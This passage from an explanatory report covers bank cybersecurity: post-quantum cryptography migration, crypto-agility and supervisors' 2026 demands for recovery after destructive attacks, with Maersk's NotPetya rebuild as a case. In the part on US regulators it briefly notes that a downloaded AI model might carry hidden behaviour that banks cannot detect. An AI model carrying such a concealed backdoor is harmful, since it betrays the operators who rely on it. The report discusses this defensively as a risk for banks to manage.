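| Loan application | 10 years | 15 years | 2041 |
| Mortgage file with identity documents | 30 years | 35 years | 2061 |

If the break comes in 2036, Z is 10. The login code and card number are safe, but the loan application and mortgage file are not. For the mortgage file, X alone exceeds Z, so even an instant migration could not protect files already recorded. Migrating faster would still protect later customers. If the bank sends 50,000 such files a year, finishing a year earlier would protect up to 50,000 more of them. Few criminals would store data for a decade in the hope of reading it later, so the main danger here is from states.

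For signatures, however, X is zero, because a thief who learns to forge logins in 2036 cannot use them to enter the bank in 2030. The bank only has to finish migrating before the break. The exception is a device with a fixed key. If a bank buys a payment terminal in 2027 and keeps it for ten years, its migration will not finish until 2037.

Z is the hardest number to estimate. Many forecasts used to put the quantum threat in 2035 or later, but Cloudflare brought its estimate forward significantly in 2026 after improvements in machines and algorithms. A mathematical shortcut for ordinary computers could arrive with much less warning, because nobody would have to build a new kind of machine. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the break comes in two years and a 90% chance that it comes in ten. A bank that needs five years to migrate its login systems would have a one-in-ten chance of spending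 three years with logins that attackers could forge, even though the average time until the break is 9.2 years.

### Moving to standards that may need replacing

Governments are telling banks to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA quickly, just as Anthropic has become less sure of the lattice mathematics behind them. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, told The Straits Times that lattice methods had "no obvious replacement" if they proved insecure.

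The advice still makes sense, because the old methods are more likely to be broken than the new ones. Suppose the chance of a break within 15 years is 60% for the old methods and 5% for the new ones. Even if the lattice papers double the risk for the new methods to 10%, a bank that moves would cut its risk from 60% to 10%. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, the review group also recommended continuing the transition, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack on lattices needs.

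A bank can also combine two methods in a hybrid, so that an attacker has to break both. With the figures above, and if the two breaks are unrelated, combining an old method with a lattice method lowers the risk only from 10% to 6%, because the old method will probably fail. Pairing the lattice method with one that has a 1% risk would lower the total to 0.1%. For signatures, a good candidate is SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that does not rely on lattices, but its signatures are larger and slower to produce.

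The old method can also protect against programming errors in the new software. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026) examines failures in software for the new signature standard and discusses signing each message twice, once with elliptic curves and once with the new method. An attacker who exploited a bug in the new code would still have to forge the elliptic-curve signature. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) disputes the arguments for using ML-KEM without an older method. Vought's memorandum allows such hybrid schemes but calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". For the next few years, the extra protection seems worth the trouble on a bank's most important connections, because the new code has not been in use for long.

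### The case for crypto-agility

Nobody can promise that the next cryptographic method will last, so many specialists now consider crypto-agility as important as the method itself. Crypto-agility is the ability to replace a method quickly without disrupting service. Vought advises agencies to specify the method in a settings file instead of writing it into each program. The agencies' key-storage systems must also handle several kinds of keys, and the NSA wants new equipment to have enough spare memory and processing power for later methods.

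Suppose a bank has 300 applications, each with its own cryptography, and one team needs two weeks to change and test each. Ten teams would need 60 weeks. If the applications all used one shared service, the bank could change the method there and spend perhaps two days testing each application, and the ten teams would finish in about 12 weeks. Converting to a shared service would be expensive, but the bank has to modify most of these applications for the current migration anyway.

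Agility also has risks. A mistake in the shared service could stop all 300 applications at once, much as CrowdStrike's file stopped millions of computers. The bank would need to introduce changes in stages and be able to reverse them. It would also have to turn off old methods promptly, because every extra method a system accepts gives attackers another chance to force a downgrade.

### How fast to move

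British officials favour urgent migration for important systems and patience elsewhere. In *NCSC advises urgent action on migration to post-quantum cryptography*, Richard Horne, chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advised most users to improve their general security and take "a measured approach" to migration. Whitehouse called the 2031 and 2035 timetable "sufficient" to manage the risk, but said organisations that can move faster should. Lyubashevsky warned that premature changes could do more harm than good.

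Banks have practical reasons not to rush to replace RSA. A rushed change to the software that checks payments could stop those payments, and the staff who would make it often also install urgent patches. Thieves also have easier ways in than breaking RSA. A firm that lacks patches or night-time monitoring, as some Korean firms did, would probably gain more this month from fixing those gaps than from replacing RSA.

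Critics think the official pace is too slow. Kemi Badenoch, leader of Britain's Conservative opposition, said of the 2031 target, "It is too long", according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. Prince told companies not to underestimate the threat. Knodel (2026) argued in *How to Respond Not if but When* that there was plenty of time, but she was writing about the lattice papers, two days before Anthropic and OpenAI described the weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

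The officials' position is sound for ordinary systems if they have judged the secret findings correctly, which banks cannot check. It is a weaker reason to wait on connections carrying information that must stay secret for decades, or on the keys that approve software updates. These are a small part of a bank's systems, but a mistake about timing would do the most damage there. The NSA advises operators to isolate and monitor equipment they cannot fix at once, and a bank could do the same with old devices until it replaces them.

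### Does the cryptography still hold?

No one has publicly shown a practical way to break the main methods that protect payments and logins, and officials familiar with the new findings say bank accounts are safe. A bank can reasonably keep relying on those methods for today's payments.

A bank has less reason to trust its cryptography to stay secure for decades. Within months, two companies testing new AI models found weaknesses in widely used cryptography that years of public research had apparently missed. More searches will follow, some by people who will not announce what they find. A bank should therefore expect to replace its cryptography more than once, and should avoid buying equipment that does not allow such replacements.

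## Supervisors' demands on banks: preparing to rebuild after a successful attack

Because banks can't count on patching every flaw in time, and attackers may no longer lack the skill to exploit those that remain, financial supervisors spent much of 2026 asking banks what they would do after a successful attack. The supervisors were testing the assumption that operators can restore service before harm spreads. In the best-known recovery from a destructive attack, a shipping company took ten days to restore most of its machines, and recovery would be harder for a bank.

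### How long a service may stop

Operational resilience is the ability to keep providing important services, or restore them in time, when systems fail. A bank first identifies the services, such as wage payments, whose loss would do serious harm, and decides how long customers and markets could manage without each one. It then traces the systems, staff and suppliers behind each service and tests whether it could restore the service within that limit. British regulators call the limit an impact tolerance, and since March 2025 they have expected banks to be able to stay within it.

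Suppose a bank has a 10% chance each year of an attack that stops its payments for 20 days, an average of two lost days a year. Better defences that halve the chance would cut the average to one day. Faster recovery that shortens the outage to two days would cut it to 0.2 days. Customers might also tolerate a two-day outage, while a 20-day outage would probably ruin the bank. But faster recovery doesn't prevent data theft, so the bank still needs its defences.

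Financial market infrastructures have less time to recover. In 2016 CPMI and IOSCO, two international committees of central banks and securities regulators, published *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures*. It applied the existing aims of a two-hour restart and same-day settlement to cyberattacks, including extreme but plausible ones. The committees also told operators to use judgement about when to restart, because a quick restart after an intrusion could let the attacker back in or pass false records to other institutions.

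### How Maersk rebuilt its network

On 27 June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The attackers had broken into the supplier of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and used its update system to deliver NotPetya. Victims saw a ransom demand, but paying could not bring back their data.

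Maersk, the Danish shipping company, used M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odessa, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired. From there NotPetya spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines, which let it into patched machines too. Maersk's ships could still sail, but staff at 17 of its 76 port terminals could not tell which containers to load or release, and customers could not book online.

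Maersk had backups of most of its servers, made three to seven days before the NotPetya attack. It had no separate backup of its domain controllers, the servers that keep track of a network's users and decide what each may do. About 150 of them around the world copied their data to one another, so each was a backup for the rest. This protects well against a broken machine or a fire, but NotPetya wiped almost all of them at once.

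One domain controller survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. The connection there was too slow to send its data to the recovery centre in England, and nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria with the disk and handed it to a colleague, who took it to London.

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Some staff worked for close to two months to finish the job. Meanwhile, employees took bookings by personal email and WhatsApp, and Snabe said shipping volumes fell by only 20%. Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

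This was a bare-metal recovery, in which an organisation rebuilds its systems and data from scratch on clean machines because it has lost the originals or no longer trusts them. Ten days is 120 times the two-hour aim, but the recovery was still remarkably fast, and it would have taken longer without the power cut in Ghana.

### Restoring a ledger

Maersk could check its restored records against physical objects, for example by sending someone to see whether a container listed in Rotterdam was there. A deposit exists only as an entry in a ledger, so a bank has to check its restored records against other records.

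Suppose an attack destroys a bank's ledger at 3 p.m., and the last clean copy dates from midnight. One customer had €1,000 at midnight, received €500 in wages at 9 a.m. and paid €800 in rent at noon. She should have €700, but the restored ledger shows €1,000. Her landlord's bank has already credited him with the €800. If her bank reopened with the midnight figures, she could spend money she no longer had, and the bank's records would not match those of her employer's and landlord's banks.

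The bank could recover both payments from the payment system's records or from the other banks. But if the landlord were a customer of the same bank, the rent would never have left that bank's books, and no outsider would have a record of it. The bank therefore needs a separate, protected log that saves such transfers as they happen.

Altered records are harder to recover from than missing ones. Suppose an intruder began changing balances 21 days before anyone noticed. Every backup made since then may contain false figures, so the bank has to restore an older one and reprocess three weeks of transactions. At two million transactions a day, that is 42 million. If computers can match 99.9% of them with outside records, people still have to examine the other 42,000. At ten minutes each, that would take 100 people almost nine working days.

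In April 2011 an attacker deleted data on about half of the servers at the South Korean bank NongHyup, and customers could not use its cash machines or online banking for days. If the attacker had also spent three weeks quietly altering records, the bank would have had to doubt the data on the surviving servers too.

### What supervisors asked for in 2026

The European Central Bank made the firmest demand. In a letter of 7 July, Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board, told the 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly to submit action plans by 31 October (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). These banks include the euro-area subsidiaries of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, *ECB tells banks*).

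Buch told the banks to assume that attackers would get past their outer defences. In the short term, she wanted faster patching, better monitoring and closer checks on suppliers, and after that she wanted the banks to replace their legacy systems. She also told them to test their backups and recovery regularly. She suggested rehearsing for a wave of very fast attacks, a zero-day that lets attackers into many systems at once, an attack that destroys data, and the loss of a cloud provider.

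The letter relies on existing law, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has bound banks since January 2025 and already requires them to manage these risks. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reported that the ECB planned no penalties for banks that fell short, but could compare their plans and intervene where it found gaps. It can intervene through qualitative measures, which require a bank to correct a weakness. In 2026 the ECB imposed new measures of this kind on 78 banks, according to Reuters' *EZB* (2026). They covered weaknesses of every kind, and there were about half as many as the year before.

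Banks started from a poor position. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of banks and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. The scores are more worrying than the 92% because a deficiency can be minor.

The deadline has passed, but banks are still waiting for the results of the ECB's assessment. On 9 November the ECB told euro-area finance ministers that it was assessing the plans (ECB (2026), *Written overview for the exchange of views*). On 1 December Buch told the European Parliament that the ECB would share good practices with the banks after examining the plans. She said that attacks had become faster and more intense over the past year, but that what banks need to do to improve their security had not really changed (Canepa and Lauer (2026), *EZB-Aufseherin Buch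 warnt vor späteren Folgen des Iran-Kriegs für Banken*). That is true of patching and access controls, but few banks have ever had to rebuild everything at once.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities across countries. FSB (2026) summarises an August letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, called for financial firms to be well able to recover and for the technology suppliers they share to be resilient. He also asked governments to support the safe release of AI models. The letter is not binding, but its most useful recommendation, quoted in The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, is that firms and suppliers prepare for several firms failing at once. A bank that plans only for its own failure will expect help from others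 that may be in the same trouble.

British authorities prefer persuasion to orders. Their July report on financial stability said firms and authorities should revisit whether their "deep cyber recovery capabilities" were adequate (MLex, *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns*, 2026). By October supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to examine bare-metal recovery, with systems entirely independent of their main ones, but did not intend to require it, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

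The Bank of England will add a frontier AI scenario to its 2027 stress test, which examines how firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore their services. An industry group rehearsed the loss of a global cloud provider in October, and the authorities scheduled a December exercise to coordinate their response to several AI-related incidents at once. They are also consulting until 26 February 2027 on guidance that explains how existing rules apply to cybersecurity without adding new ones (Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026)).

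American regulators have focused more on the AI that banks themselves use. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators have asked banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology and whether AI agents help run their cyber defences. They want to know what limits the agents have, who approves their actions, whether the bank can trace each decision, and how it would shut an agent down. Khaleej Times reported that in October the regulators were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do.

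An AI agent that defends a network can also cause an outage. If an agent reviewed 10,000 alerts a day and wrongly disconnected a machine in 0.1% of cases, it would cut off ten healthy machines a day, one of which might handle payments. Requiring a person to approve every disconnection would reduce mistakes but give an intruder more time, a trade-off the ESRB also describes. The risk of using Chinese models is harder to judge. A bank can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending data abroad, but it has no reliable way to check the model for hidden behaviour.

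| Authority | Main step in 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | Action plans from 110 banks by 31 October | Relies on binding EU law, with no planned penalties |
| Financial Stability Board | Letter to the G20 | None |
| Bank of England | Work on bare-metal recovery and a 2027 stress test | Existing rules, with guidance under consultation |
| US bank regulators | Questions about AI agents and Chinese models | Information gathering, with no new instructions |

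### What supervisors can see of suppliers

On 31 July, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (ESAs) warned in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) that AI tools could attack shared infrastructure and single points of failure. They identify those points largely from the registers of technology contracts that DORA requires.

The registers let authorities count how many firms depend on a supplier. In November 2025 they used the registers to designate 19 critical providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Officials can now request information from these companies, inspect them and recommend changes. A register can also show important subcontractors, so it may reveal that two banks with different software suppliers depend on the same cloud.

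But a register describes contracts and contains little information about how systems work. It would not have shown that two backup controllers at Google's London site had the same faulty logic, or that a CrowdStrike file could stop a bank's computers. Some financial firms are also exempt from keeping one, so the ESRB warns that the registers can't give a complete picture of the system.

These gaps matter because suppliers are involved in many failures. Buch told the European Parliament that about 40% of the incidents reported under DORA were connected with outside providers, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis. That is about twice the share of major incidents that originated with a provider in the ECB data reported by Portfolio.

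Britain has a separate regime for critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. The Treasury must designate a supplier before regulators can set rules for its services to finance and require tests. In April 2026 Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused". A minister said the government expected to make its first decisions that year but would not name the companies under consideration (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)).

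Neither regime gives supervisors authority over a volunteer like Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils, or a clear view of which products contain his code. Both regimes are best suited to large, identifiable companies, so they cover a cloud outage well but a flaw in a small shared component much less well.

### From an outage to a financial crisis

An outage becomes a financial crisis only if it damages institutions that were otherwise sound. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 describes three ways this could happen. People may lose confidence in an institution, a service may have no substitute, or problems may spread through the links between firms. The payment gridlock in the example of banks A, B and C illustrates the third.

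Withdrawals are the most familiar danger. Suppose a bank with €10 billion of deposits keeps €1.5 billion in cash and central bank reserves, and an attack stops its payments for three days. Customers can't withdraw their money during the outage, which protects the bank's cash but gives them a reason to move it elsewhere when service returns. If they then withdraw 20% of the deposits, or €2 billion, the bank is €500 million short.

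If a bank has to raise €500 million quickly by selling bonds at 10% below their recorded value, it must sell about €556 million of them and lose about €56 million. One bank could probably absorb that loss. If ten banks sold the same bonds on the same day, the price would fall further, and other banks that owned them would lose money even if they had no outage themselves.

A central bank can prevent the forced sale by lending the €500 million against the bonds, if reliable records show which bonds the commercial bank owns and whether it has already pledged them elsewhere. Deposit insurance also depends on records. EU schemes protect up to €100,000 per customer at each bank and should normally repay customers within seven working days of a failure, but they can't pay the right amounts without knowing each customer's balance.

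The IMF found that smaller American banks had modest but somewhat persistent withdrawals after cyberattacks, and no cyber incident had caused a systemic crisis by the time of its study. But bank runs with other causes have become very fast. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, after the bank disclosed losses on its bonds. The case shows how quickly depositors can move money online, though an outage might not frighten them as much as losses did. In October 2026 the IMF warned again that a major attack on a critical service or institution could undermine confidence.

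In one hypothetical ESRB scenario, a similar result occurs without any large outage. Criminals obtain frontier models and attack smaller banks, crypto firms and other financial companies. Most of the banks suffer only minor losses, and authorities have to take over just one. Customers of small banks nevertheless start moving their deposits to large ones. Rating agencies downgrade the smaller banks, which then pay more to borrow and lose still more money to larger competitors.

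The ESRB wrote the scenario to illustrate a mechanism and did not estimate its probability. The scenario's weakest step is the assumption that minor losses lead to lasting withdrawals. Insured customers have little reason to leave a bank that repays stolen money the same day, as Bank SinoPac did, but they have more reason if attacks keep interrupting access to their accounts. Companies are more likely to withdraw their money first, because their balances often exceed the insurance limit and they have wages to pay.

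If the attack instead stopped a central payment or settlement system, customers could not avoid the disruption by changing banks. The ESRB considers these systems especially vulnerable for that reason. Good recovery matters most for them, and the two-hour aim is easier to justify than it would be for a single bank's savings accounts.

### Who should pay for recovery

Independent recovery systems are expensive to build and maintain, and a bank may never use one. Suppose such a system costs €40 million a year and would prevent a destructive attack from causing losses of €2 billion to the bank and €10 billion to everyone else. The bank's own avoided losses would cover the cost if such attacks happened at least once every 50 years on average, but if everyone's losses are counted, once every 300 years would be enough.

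That difference is the main argument for supervisory pressure, and it weakens the British case for relying on collaboration. InfoCom reported that in July Bailey called the ECB's warning reasonable but preferred a less prescriptive approach based on sharing knowledge about flaws. British officials have a practical reason for caution, because nobody yet knows which recovery design works best and a detailed rule could lock banks into the wrong one. Supervisors could largely avoid that problem by requiring banks to demonstrate that they can recover within a set time, while letting them choose the method.

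Banks can also limit the cost by duplicating only the applications they need for essential services. A bank with 300 applications might be able to show balances, make payments and supply cash with 20 of them. Customers can do without others, such as a mortgage calculator, for a month.

Small banks have a stronger complaint because, as the ESRB acknowledges, some security costs, such as licences, staff and dealing with regulators, do not shrink with the size of the bank. If basic recovery costs €5 million a year, that is 0.01% of assets for a bank with €50 billion but 1% for a bank with €500 million, and the smaller bank's bill could easily exceed its annual profit. The ECB sent its letter only to large banks, but law firms expect national supervisors to make similar demands of smaller ones, according to Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats*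 (2026).

The ESRB suggests that institutions extend the industry schemes through which they already share some of this work. If 50 small banks shared a €5 million recovery centre, each would pay €100,000. But any flaw in the centre would affect all 50, and an attack on it could leave them all without a backup. Sharing the centre would be a sensible way to save money if each bank also kept its own protected copy of its accounts.

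Backups may contain the same flaw as the systems they replace. If attackers entered through a zero-day in an operating system, they can use it again to enter a standby that runs the same system. An older copy may also contain a backdoor the attackers installed. In the letter, Buch asks banks to separate parts of their networks so that an intruder cannot move freely between them, but this separation does not clean an infected copy. The bank has to restore data separately from programs, install clean copies of the programs, and fix the flaw the attackers used before it reconnects its systems.

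An American industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor follows part of this approach. Participating institutions save their customers' account data every night in a vault separate from their other systems. They use a standard format so that another institution or platform could read the data if the original bank's programs were unusable. The bank would still have to reconstruct up to a day of transactions. Running different software on the standby system would further reduce the risk of a shared flaw, but the bank would have to maintain both versions and make sure they calculated the same balances.

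Banks also object that they can't repair their suppliers' code. Buch replies that they remain "fully accountable" for the risks of outsourced services. A bank can ask suppliers how quickly they patch, and DORA specifies terms that the contracts should contain, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*. The bank can also isolate a supplier's product or arrange to work without it. Euro-area supervisors are asking banks to map their use of AI and make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way, Khaleej Times reports.

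This reply is only partly convincing. A large bank may persuade a supplier to change its software, but a small one has little chance with a global cloud company. The ESRB concedes that action by individual banks is unlikely to be enough when they share the same weakness. It wants software makers, AI companies, open-source maintainers and authorities to act together, and Bailey's letter to the G20 also addressed both suppliers and banks. Holding banks accountable is still useful where they have a choice, for example over whether one supplier's failure can stop all their payments.

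Supervision takes up the time of some of the specialists who would do this work. AFME, a trade body for financial firms in Europe, urged the ECB to delay inspections and simulated attacks and to cancel that year's questionnaire on IT risk. The ECB postponed the questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and said it would consider other changes case by case. That seems a reasonable compromise, because the questionnaire can wait, but a simulated attack may be the only way for a bank to learn that its recovery plan does not work.

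### A plan and a timed rebuild

Operators can often restore service within a day when equipment fails and the records survive, as they did at T2 in February 2025. There is much less evidence that they could do so after an attack that destroys systems or casts doubt on their records. In the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test, 109 banks explained how they would respond to an attack on the databases of their core systems, but only 28 had to carry out an actual recovery test. A person familiar with supervisors' thinking told Reuters in October 2026 that significant gaps remained at some euro-area firms.

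A bank should therefore test whether it can restore its ledger before harm spreads, rather than assume it can. A useful test would start with empty machines and a protected copy of the data, and end when the balances agreed with the records of the payment systems and other banks. If that took four days and the limit was two, the bank would at least know what to fix. The ECB now has action plans from the banks it supervises, but it can't tell from a plan how long a rebuild would take.
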